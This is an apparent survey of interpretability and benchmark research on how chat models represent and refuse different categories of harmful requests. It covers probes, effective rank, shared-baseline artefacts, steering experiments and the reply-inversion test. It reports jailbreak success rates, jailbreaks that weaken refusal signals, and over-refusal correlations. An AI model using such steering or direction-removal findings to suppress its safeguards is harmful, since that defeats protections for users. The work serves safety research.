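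More recent models also score unevenly across categories. Ma and colleagues tested 23 of them for harmful generation, rather than for refusal as Zeng and colleagues did. They gave each model a routine-looking technical task that led it to write harmful examples, and collected more than 80,000 of these across 57 subcategories. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average of an automatic rating of how harmful the text is and the rate at which GPT-4o-mini found it more harmful than another model's text in the same category.

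Every model produced harmful text in all 15 categories, but the pattern of scores across categories differed between models. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for help with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising text. The main comparison used only one subcategory per category, so GLM's fraud score covers financial scams but not phishing or forged documents. The two parts of the score correlated only moderately (0.41).

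Models with similar overall rates of unsafe answers can still differ on specific kinds of harm. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compares three models that gave unsafe answers to between 18.6% and 20.9% of prompts overall. Their rates differed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the crime and violence category, but by up to 8.3 points in its animal welfare subcategory. Some of the larger gap is probably due to chance, because the subcategory has fewer prompts.

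### Whether scores rise and fall together

If models differed only in how strict they are in general, a model that did better than another on hate should also do better on weapons and privacy. Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of prediction with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and prompts as exam questions. In one common form, the probability that model i passes prompt j is

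P = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the prompt's difficulty, and a_j measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. As in a probe, σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The formula can account for uneven scores because some prompts can be much harder than others. It assumes that one ability per model is enough, which researchers can test by giving each model several abilities and checking whether the predictions improve.

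In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the results of 81 models, the newest from late 2025, on 398 HarmBench prompts. An answer passed only if two judging models both gave it the top score. They fitted each version to 80% of the results, predicted the rest, and measured the error by log-loss, where lower is better. The best version with one ability had an error of 0.322, and using a separate ability for each of HarmBench's seven harm categories reduced the error to 0.255.

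The seven abilities were still closely related. Leaving copyright aside, their correlations were often between about 0.65 and 0.85, so a model that was good at refusing cybercrime requests was usually good at refusing requests involving chemical weapons and harassment too. Copyright had correlations of only 0.34 to 0.64 with the other categories. Stewart and colleagues plausibly attribute this to memorisation, since whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text in training, rather than on its tendency to refuse.

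A division that ignored most of the harm categories predicted passes almost as well. Stewart and colleagues sorted the prompts into direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright, and estimated one ability per model for each type. This required far fewer estimates and gave an error of 0.258. The way a request is made therefore seems to matter about as much for predicting a pass as the kind of harm involved.

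With the copyright prompts removed, one ability gave an error of 0.293 and two gave 0.278. The second ability still reduced the error in every test, but by much less than before, which suggests that the copyright prompts caused much of the original misfit.

The choice of score also affects comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups differed on 13 prompts. They differed on only two, both about cybercrime, when the researchers matched them within each harm category instead. The researchers caution that matching within a category can also hide real differences between companies in that category.

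Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared whole benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and looked for common factors in the results of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The benchmarks measured truthfulness and the tendency to refuse harmless requests as well as harm, so the low figure for one factor does not mean that scores for different harm categories diverge.

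Models ranked very similarly on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. Both benchmarks had correlations of about −0.7 with a third that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that refused more harmful requests thus tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Much of the agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may therefore reflect a general readiness to refuse rather than an ability to recognise harm.

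OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. Zeng and colleagues link this change to the low refusal rates of newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on military requests, below 10%, but one of those versions dates from November 2023, before the change. The decline also extended beyond military requests, since the average refusal rate across the categories in OpenAI's policy fell from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest.

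### Why uneven scores do not settle the question

A single internal measure of harm with one threshold for all requests can produce uneven scores, but it doesn't easily explain why one model is stricter on sex and another on medicine. Thresholds that vary by topic can explain this difference. Suppose two chatbots both compute a harm score of 0.5 for a request for an erotic story and for a question about the dose of a strong painkiller. One refuses sexual requests above 0.3 and medical ones above 0.7, while the other has the thresholds reversed. The first refuses the story and answers the medical question, and the second does the opposite. Their benchmark profiles would look like evidence for separate mechanisms, even though both chatbots measure harm in the same way.

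Such thresholds could easily arise in training. Anthropic's policy prohibits erotic stories but allows medical recommendations under certain conditions. A company that trains its model on examples of what to refuse will probably include more examples of content it prohibits than of content it allows conditionally. The model would then have to distinguish sex from medicine, which any language model does. The categories would affect what the model refuses without dividing its recognition of harm into separate kinds.

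Differences in knowledge can also make a model's harmful output uneven across categories. A model trained on thousands of scam emails and few virology papers may write a convincing scam but a useless protocol for growing a virus, even if the same mechanism determines whether it complies with either request.

The high correlations between categories are just as ambiguous. A company that invests heavily in safety training will probably cover hate, weapons and fraud, while one that invests little may neglect all three. Scores across the 81 models would then rise and fall together even if each model had a separate mechanism for each of the seven categories. The correlations only describe differences between models, so to learn whether a model handles harm in one way or in seven, researchers have to look at what a single model computes before it answers.

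## Fifty-five probes for fifty-five kinds of harm, and what the method itself contributes

Shah and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and compared the directions the probes found. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. If the model had a separate mechanism for each kind of harm, the directions should differ widely, but in nearly every layer they almost coincided. This agreement suggests a single axis of harm, though much of it could arise because the probes shared the same harmless examples.

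### Training and testing the probes

Shah and colleagues trained each probe to distinguish ten CatQA questions from ten prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They took activations from every token of each prompt at the output of the attention step, where a layer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. They set aside a tenth of the data for testing.

On this test data, the probes were right about 90% of the time. Every probe was more than 84% accurate, and no subcategory stood out as easier or harder. Probes on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, averaged 89%. Probes on a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct, also averaged 89%.

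The probes did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Shah and colleagues tested them on 100 requests from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, counting a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. This rule classified 65% of prompts correctly on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. It usually classified the maths problems as safe but missed many harmful requests, mainly in the earliest and latest layers. It missed even more on Qwen2.

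The gap may be partly because CatQA's sample questions begin with "How can I". Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations for these three words are the same whether the question goes on to ask about a bomb or a cake. A probe that labels these tokens as harmful can only be responding to the phrasing.

### What an effective rank of 1 means

To measure how much the probes differ, Shah and colleagues stacked their weight vectors into a table with 55 rows and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction that captures as much as possible of all the vectors, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The energy of a direction is the sum of the squared components of the vectors along it. The **effective rank** K is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share τ of the total energy:

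K = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ }

Here σ₁² is the energy of the best direction, σ₂² that of the second best, and so on. For example, two probes with weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) have energy 9 + 9 = 18 along the first axis and 1 + 1 = 2 along the second. The first axis holds 90% of the total, so the effective rank is 1 at a 90% threshold and 2 at a 95% threshold.

If the 55 probes were equally long and all at right angles to each other, the effective rank at 95% would be 53. Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 in every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. In Qwen2, it fell to 1 only at lower thresholds.

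This result says something quite precise about the angles between the probes. Let u be the best direction, w_k the weights of probe k, and θ_k the angle between them. The component of w_k along u is |w_k| cos θ_k, so the share of the energy that u holds is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) = Σ |w_k|² cos² θ_k / Σ |w_k|²

The share is therefore an average of squared cosines, in which longer probes count for more. If the share is at least 0.95, a typical probe's cosine similarity with the shared direction is at least √0.95, or about 0.97, so the angle between them is 13 degrees or less.

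One or two unusual subcategories could still go unnoticed, but not a whole CatQA category with its five subcategories. If all 55 probes were equally long, two could lie at right angles to u without bringing the share below 95%, provided the other 53 matched u exactly.

### Whether the probes group as CatQA does

The small differences between the probes might still follow CatQA's eleven broader categories. The five fraud probes, for instance, might lie closer to each other than to the rest. Shah and colleagues tested this by grouping the probes with k-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby vectors, and comparing the clusters with CatQA's categories.

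They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index goes through every pair of items and counts how often two groupings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. The 55 subcategories form 1,485 pairs, and CatQA puts only 110 of them in the same category. Two random groupings into eleven sets of five would agree on about 86% of the pairs, simply because both keep most pairs apart. The adjusted index corrects for this:

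ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random one. Across Llama's 32 layers, it averaged about 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.072. If k-means had also formed eleven groups of five, about 8 of CatQA's 110 same-category pairs would have ended up together by chance, and about 15 at the best layer.

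The probes may have been too noisy to reveal the human categories even if the model uses them. Probes that measured the differences between subcategories well should have clustered at least by topic, but ten questions per subcategory may be too few for that. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method is imprecise and may not find the exact direction for each subcategory. K-means can also separate probes that point the same way but differ in length. Overlaps in CatQA, such as its two weapons subcategories under different headings, also partly explain the mismatch between the clusters and the human categories, since even a sensible clustering would have broken up some of the human groups.

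### How shared harmless prompts can make the probes agree

The close agreement between the probes could come from the harmless prompts. Suppose a researcher computes a direction for each category as a difference of means, always with the same harmless prompts. Let g be the average activation over all harmful prompts (here a point, not a direction), s the average over the harmless ones, and c_k whatever sets category k apart from other harmful prompts. The average for category k is then g + c_k, and its direction is

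v_k = (g + c_k) − s = (g − s) + c_k

The part in brackets is the same for every category. Suppose it has length 3, each c_k has length 1, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. For any two categories j and k,

v_j · v_k = 3² = 9

|v_j| = |v_k| = √(3² + 1²) = √10

cosine similarity = 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

This calculation doesn't require g − s to have anything to do with harm. If the harmful prompts were all questions and the harmless ones all commands, the difference between questions and commands could account for most of the length of 3. Fifty-five sets of questions about fishing, knitting and other hobbies could then produce the same cosines when compared with the same commands. Training probes on such sets would be a useful control, but Shah and colleagues don't report one.

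The example also shows how much the effective rank depends on its threshold. With 55 such directions, the single direction that captures the most energy holds 90.2% of it, so the effective rank at 90% is 1. The remaining energy is spread evenly over 54 others, so reaching 95% takes 28 directions. For the effective rank to be 1 at 95%, the shared part would have to be about 4.3 times as long as the specific parts. Even then, there would still be 55 specific parts, each at right angles to all the others, because an effective rank of 1 only means that the specific parts are short relative to the shared part.

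If a probe's weights start at zero and each class has equally many examples, the first step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the weights along the difference of means, v_k. Later steps adjust them to the examples the probe still gets wrong, so the trained weights are not exactly a difference of means.

Subtracting the average of the 55 probes before calculating the effective rank would remove the shared part, whatever its source. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, illustrates how much a common offset can matter. It groups the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m, into clusters and compares their centres. The average cosine similarity between the centres was 0.362, but subtracting the overall mean reduced it to 0.002.

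Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two kinds of request that Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses: harmful ones, and questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. They computed a direction for each kind against the same harmless factual questions, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. To try to rule out an effect of this shared baseline, which they call the "shared-anchor artifact", they then trained a classifier on the two kinds of request without the factual questions. It distinguished them perfectly on prompts it had not seen, with average scores of +81 for harmful requests and −78 for questions about the model. The factual questions averaged about +3.

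This shows that the two kinds of request differ, which their topics would ensure anyway, but not how much of the 0.25 similarity comes from the factual questions. The main problem with shared harmless prompts is that they can make categories look too similar, which a test for differences cannot detect.

### What else separates harmful prompts from Alpaca

The difference g − s can also reflect ways the two sets of prompts differ that have nothing to do with harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every prompt in AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests, ends with a full stop, but almost none of the Alpaca prompts do. A classifier that uses only the final punctuation mark can therefore separate the two almost perfectly.

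Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the twelve small models tested, even a random direction reached between 0.54 and 0.74 once its sign was set to favour detection. Harmful and harmless prompts apparently differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction picks up some of the differences.

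Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) tested the role of phrasing more directly. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from Alpaca prompts, then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content with something harmless while keeping the grammar. A question about making a bomb, for instance, became one about making bread. On the same Llama model that Shah and colleagues used, a probe trained with AdvBench still flagged 79% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased these versions, the probe flagged only 4%.

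Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases, without using the model's activations. Its accuracy was above 95% on most combinations of datasets, only slightly lower than the probes' accuracy. High accuracy against Alpaca is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

Shah and colleagues also ran 300 snippets from a dataset on toxic language through Llama and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several CatQA probes. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 had nine words in common, including "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The tenth and lowest-scoring word was "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft. Like the formula for v_k, the two lists have a large shared part that has little to do with harm and a small part that fits the category.

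Still, activations contain more than vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe questions contain the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another asks how to kill a person. In four models, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, even on types of question that were not in the training data.

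The advantage was less consistent on other datasets, ranging from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were not, so they responded partly to harm and partly to its appearance. A probe trained against Alpaca is less likely to use the information about harm, because the wording already distinguishes most of its examples.

Llorente-Saguer's results are more favourable to probes trained against Alpaca. Directions computed from AdvBench and Alpaca also separated the harmful requests in HarmBench from XSTest's safe questions, with an average AUROC of 0.98. These results may be compatible with the failures that Wang and colleagues report, because the two studies used different measures. Wang and colleagues counted correct labels at a fixed cut-off, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all scores drop on a new dataset, a probe can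 label most harmful prompts safe even though it still ranks them above the safe ones. The studies also used different models and layers, and Llorente-Saguer removed punctuation, which eliminated one of the shortcuts.

### Removing the shared direction

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still right 87% of the time on Llama and 89% on Qwen2, which suggests that no single direction holds all the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The new probes' directions were also largely alike, with a single direction accounting for at least 84% of their energy in every layer of Llama.

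Shah and colleagues suggest that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation. But the new probes are also linear, so their success shows only that CatQA and Alpaca prompts differ along more than one linear direction. Because the prompts differ in topic and phrasing as well as harmfulness, they would differ along more than one direction even if harm itself lay on a single axis. The result therefore provides little evidence of how many directions harm has.

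Llorente-Saguer got a very different result from a similar test. In four chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, removing the difference of means reduced the average AUROC of a newly fitted direction from 0.98 to 0.60. In two of the models, detection was barely better than guessing.

The results may differ partly because the studies removed different things. Removing the difference of means gives the two sets of training prompts the same average. A trained probe's weights can point well away from that difference, so removing the probe's direction may leave much of the difference in place. Llorente-Saguer's test was also harder, because the new direction had to work on datasets not used to fit it.

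Shah and colleagues also tested whether the shared direction affects what the model writes. They gave Llama 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench and had another model judge the answers. Without intervention, 89% of the answers were safe. Removing the shared direction raised this to 91%, and so did removing all 55 directions. If Llama relied on these directions to recognise requests it should refuse, removing them would have led to fewer safe answers.

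Steering had a larger effect. When Shah and colleagues pushed the activations away from the harmful side, the share of safe answers rose as high as 100%, and scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell slightly. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, from 94% to 50% on Llama, but left it at 100% on Qwen2.

The shared direction can therefore influence Llama's answers, but that doesn't show that it represents harm. Pushing activations away from CatQA questions also pushes them towards Alpaca prompts, which may make the model respond as if it had received an ordinary instruction. Steering by the difference between harmless questions and harmless commands would be a useful comparison.

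### Several harm directions in one model

Researchers have to choose how to turn a prompt of many tokens into a single vector. Llorente-Saguer compared two common methods on the same four chat models. One takes each vector entry's highest value across the prompt's tokens. The other uses only the vector for the last token before the model starts to answer.

At the same layer, the two methods gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.3). Each direction detected harm with an AUROC of at least 0.9, even when Llorente-Saguer applied it to vectors from the other method. Removing the last-token direction reduced detection by 0.19 to 0.40 with last-token vectors, but changed it by at most 0.02 with vectors from the other method.

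Both directions came from the same models and were meant to capture harm in general, yet they were much less alike than Shah and colleagues' probes for 55 different kinds of harm. Cosine similarities between categories are therefore comparable only if researchers extracted the activations in the same way. Two directions can also be nearly at right angles and still both detect harm in general, so a low similarity between the directions for hate and privacy would not by itself show that a model treats them as different kinds of harm or uses separate mechanisms to detect them.

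The choice of layer also matters. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) tracks the self-harm direction across the layers of four models. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but the averages between the first and last thirds of the layers were 0.14 to 0.38. Comparing self-harm at an early layer with hate at a late one could therefore show a large difference unrelated to the categories.

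Further training can also rotate a harm direction. Tsatsos found rotations of 17 to 35 degrees between base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots, and models built from them, but the old probes worked almost as well on the new models. Llorente-Saguer found that chat training rotated Gemma-3's harm direction by 73 degrees. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old direction caught only 18% of harmful prompts in the chat model, while a newly computed direction caught 75%.

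### Harm directions from random weights to a finished chatbot

The method's weaknesses are easiest to see in an untrained model. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, follows harm directions through 39 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. The study is a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. The forum automatically rejected another version under its rule against text written or edited with language models. That rule concerns the prose rather than the experiments, and the researchers have published their code and directions.

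They took seven categories from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, nonviolent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they computed a difference of means at layer 15 from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 Alpaca prompts. They used a hundred times as many harmful prompts per category as Shah and colleagues did, so noise should be much less of a problem.

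Detection was already near its ceiling at the first snapshot. A network with random weights cannot have learned a concept of harm, but it still turns different words into different activations, so a direction can separate harmful prompts by the words that are more common in them. A direction separating true from false statements about cities did not start near the ceiling. The high early scores therefore seem to come from the harm datasets and not from the method alone.

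Pace and colleagues then had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. Early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, although violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. On the altered prompts from Wang and colleagues, which keep the grammar and replace the harmful content, the untrained network scored close to chance and detection improved over training. That improvement is much better evidence that OLMo learns something about harm than the high scores on the original data are.

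The steering results were similar. Adding directions from the earliest snapshots to the finished chat model often produced garbled text and did not reliably change how often the model refused, even though these directions detected harm almost perfectly. Directions from about step 100,000 of training onward had modest but predictable effects, and those from the chat-training stages worked much better. Pushing towards harm raised refusals sharply, but pushing away reduced them only a little.

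The seven directions never merged into one. Their similarity to the general harm direction changed abruptly in the first thousand or so steps, then stayed broadly stable. Violence and nonviolent crime stayed close to the general direction, and financial crime and drug abuse often did too. Discrimination was further away, hate speech further still, and privacy was clearly the furthest. The first stage of chat training moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction, but differences remained in the finished model.

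Because all seven directions used Alpaca prompts as the harmless side, they would share a component even if the model had no general concept of harm. Some of the grouping also appeared with random weights, so part of it must come from the wording of the prompts. During training, the seven categories and the harmless prompts all shifted at nearly the same points, which suggests that training reorganised the activations as a whole instead of refining the representation of one kind of harm at a time.

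Privacy's separation from the other categories is more informative than the shared component, because using the same harmless prompts for every category should have pulled privacy towards the others too. But it does not show that OLMo treats privacy violations as a different kind of harm. In the earlier example, if the part specific to privacy had length 2 instead of 1, its cosine similarity with the other categories would fall from 0.9 to 0.79. Unusual subject matter could make that part longer, since requests for private data may often mention addresses and phone numbers. Using harmless prompts on the same topics would remove much of this effect and give a fairer test.

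## What is left of a category once general harm is removed

To test fairly whether a category has its own kind of harm, researchers need harmless prompts on the same topics. They also have to choose which token's activations to read, because activations at some tokens may reflect refusal more than recognition of harm.

### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's answer should begin. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often without these tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

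On prompts a model handles correctly, harm and refusal always go together. The researchers therefore looked at the model's mistakes: harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. They checked whether each of these requests lay closer to the harmful requests the model had refused or to the harmless ones it had answered.

The requests the model handled wrongly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, where a harmful request lay closer to other harmful requests even if the model had answered it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by what the model did, so the same harmful request lay closer to the harmless ones the model had answered.

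Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. Those activations might also contain a classification of the request as harmful or harmless, but a mistaken one. If the model misclassified a harmful request as harmless, the request's activations would group with those of harmless requests, and the model would answer it.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Low similarity doesn't establish that the directions represent different things, since Llorente-Saguer found two directions about 73 degrees apart that both detected harm. Adding either of Zhao and colleagues' directions also made the models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test in which the two would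 have different effects.

### The reply-inversion test

The reply-inversion test gives the model a statement of what a user wants to do, such as make a cake, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A harmful request would normally lead to words of refusal, but here the correct answer is "Certainly", which is how a compliant answer often begins. A direction that represents harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", while one that only favours words of refusal should push it towards "No".

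Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcome with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The refusal direction's result for the cake is not very informative, because the model already answered "No". The bomb is a better test. If the new answer were a judgement, it would mean that making a bomb is harmless, which is an odd effect for a direction that represents harm. The direction more plausibly raises the probability of refusal words, whatever the question.

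The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal when the user asks for a cake recipe and to "Certainly" when the user asks whether the recipe could cause harm. Both responses would be appropriate if the request were harmful, so the direction cannot simply favour one set of words. The test provides less evidence about refusal, because a model that answers "No" has still answered the question. The "refusal direction" might represent typical words of refusal without representing the act of declining.

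Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. A model could therefore represent the harm in hateful requests and in requests for private data differently, and then refuse both in much the same way.

Attempts to get around a model's safeguards also affected recognition less than refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place, and training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a filter for harmful prompts. With Qwen2, the filter correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen for unsafe content.

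### Building a residual from matched prompts

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Soyeon Park and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST examined what remains of a category's harm direction after general harm is removed. They used three chat models from 2024: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

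The researchers made 100 pairs of prompts for each of CatQA's 11 categories, 20 per subcategory. The two prompts in each pair closely matched in topic and sentence form. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a plan to secretly grow cannabis indoors, and the harmless one is the same request for heirloom tomatoes. They used another 100 pairs, drawn about evenly from all the categories, to find the general harm direction.

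Park and colleagues read activations at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had done. That token may be only a punctuation mark, so matched prompts are especially important there. In the examples Park and colleagues published, both prompts in a pair end with the same punctuation mark. *HARC* (2026) also reads harmfulness at this position, but it computes the direction from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 unrelated harmless prompts, so the direction may partly reflect differences in phrasing or punctuation between the two collections.

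For each category, they then computed the residual:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · ĝ) ĝ

Here v_c is the category's harm direction, g is the general harm direction, and ĝ is g divided by its length. The calculation is separate for each layer.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and g were (3, 4). Its length is 5, so ĝ = (0.6, 0.8). If the direction for hate were (7, 1), the residual would be

v_hate · ĝ = 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5

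r_hate = (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)

The residual is at right angles to g, since 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, and has length 5. If the direction for fraud were (4, 3), the same steps would give a residual of (1.12, −0.84), with length 1.4. In this example, the fraud direction would be almost entirely general harm, while half of the squared length of the hate direction would be specific to hate.

Park and colleagues removed such differences in length before steering by rescaling every residual to the same fraction of the length of g. If that fraction were a quarter, the residuals for hate and fraud in the example would both become (1, −0.75) and have identical effects. The experiment can show what a residual's direction does to a model, but not how much the residual contributes to the model's response to an ordinary hateful or fraudulent request, because a very short residual could have a large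 effect after rescaling and hardly matter otherwise.

The choice of prompts also affects the residuals. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal always coincided in their data. Reading the activations before the closing tokens should reduce the influence of refusal but may not remove it.

### Hate and adult content

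Park and colleagues tested whether a residual carries harm by running the reply-inversion test on about 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. They added the residual to the instruction's tokens at every layer, then counted how many more answers had "Certainly" within the first 40 characters.

The residuals for adult content and for CatQA's combined category of hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects. The residuals for the other five categories (malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice) had effects that were weak or close to the baseline. For these five, the residual seems mostly to represent the topic, while the model's representation of their harmfulness lies largely along the general direction.

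The order of the categories was very similar in all three models. The researchers measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical:

| Models compared | Judging requests harmful | Refusing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

With 11 categories, swapping three pairs of neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.59, a category's rank typically differs by almost three places between the two models. The results also held on a second set of 100 instructions.

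The prompt pairs probably influenced the order too, so the agreement does not mean that each model arrived at the same categories of harm by itself. One hate pair contrasts a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman with a post celebrating the group's contributions, so the prompts share a topic but only the first is hostile. One adult-content pair contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one, so sexual content separates the two prompts. In one fraud pair, by contrast, the harmful prompt asks how to claim someone's tax refund with a stolen ID and the harmless prompt asks how to claim one's own, and neither is openly hostile or explicit.

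The residuals for hate and adult content may represent hostility and sexual content. If steering with these residuals makes a request for a pancake recipe seem hostile or pornographic, the model could reasonably answer that the request might cause harm. Part of a fraud residual might represent identity documents or invoices, which are not harmful in themselves.

The choice of categories also affects which residuals carry harm, because it determines the general direction. Suppose a model represented crime along (1, 0) and offensive content along (0, 1), and a taxonomy had nine categories of crime and two of offensive content. The general direction would be proportional to (9, 2). The residual of an offensive content category would keep 98% of the length of its harm direction, while the residual of a crime category would keep only 22%. With two categories of crime and nine of offensive content,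 the figures would swap without any change in the model.

CatQA resembles this example, since fraud, economic harm, malware, illegal activity and privacy violation all mostly concern crime or deception. The order of its categories may therefore partly reflect how many of the other categories each one resembles. Repeating the experiment with a different taxonomy would test this.

Pace and colleagues used a different set of categories and found that hate speech and privacy were furthest from general harm in OLMo. The result for hate speech fits Park and colleagues' finding, but their privacy residual had only a small effect on harm judgements. So a category can be far from general harm because of its topic, even if it has little harm specific to it.

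The experiment does not show how specific each residual is to its category. Removing g from two directions doesn't remove everything they share, so the residuals for hate and physical harm might both contain aggression. Park and colleagues tested whether the hate residual makes unrelated harmless requests look harmful, but not whether it detects hateful requests better than it detects other harmful ones.

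### A harmful judgement without a refusal

Park and colleagues also added each residual while asking the models to carry out the harmless instructions, and this time they added it to the template's closing tokens as well. Some residuals made the models refuse, but the ranking of categories by refusals varied more between models than the ranking by judgements of harm. The residual for adult content, for instance, caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

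Within each model, residuals that made more requests look harmful usually caused more refusals, with correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. The hate residual was an exception in Qwen. It increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases, whereas the illegal-activity residual increased judgements of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

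These percentages fit a set of 99 instructions, which would mean one refusal for hate and seven for illegal activity. A difference of six refusals could be due to chance, but the difference in judgements, about 55 answers, is much too large for that. Qwen can therefore judge many requests harmful and still carry them out, at least when a researcher adds the signal.

The researchers counted refusals crudely, by searching each answer for ten phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This method misses a refusal worded "I won't help with that" and wrongly counts "I can't wait to hear how it turns out" as a refusal. Some of the disagreement between models may come from how they phrase refusals.

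Effect sizes also can't be compared between models. Park and colleagues steered Gemma and Llama with 0.25 times the length of g, but used 0.6 times the length of g for Qwen because the lower strength had little effect. The category rankings can be compared only if they don't depend on steering strength.

### Why orthogonal does not mean independent

The researchers subtract everything that lies along g, the general-harm direction, so a residual is orthogonal to it. Steering with the residual therefore leaves general harm unchanged at the layer where the residual and g were computed, but later layers can turn a change along the residual into a change along g.

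Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for general harm and the second for hostility. If hostility is positive, the next layer adds half of it to general harm. Otherwise, the layer leaves both numbers unchanged. A harmless request starts at (0, 0). Adding (0, 2) changes only hostility, so the change is at right angles to the general harm direction, (1, 0). The next layer turns (0, 2) into (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with that direction.

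Park and colleagues looked for this effect by adding a residual at a single layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction. They measured how much the cosine similarity between the activation and general harm changed in each later layer, and averaged the changes. As a control, they did the same with five random directions, also orthogonal to general harm.

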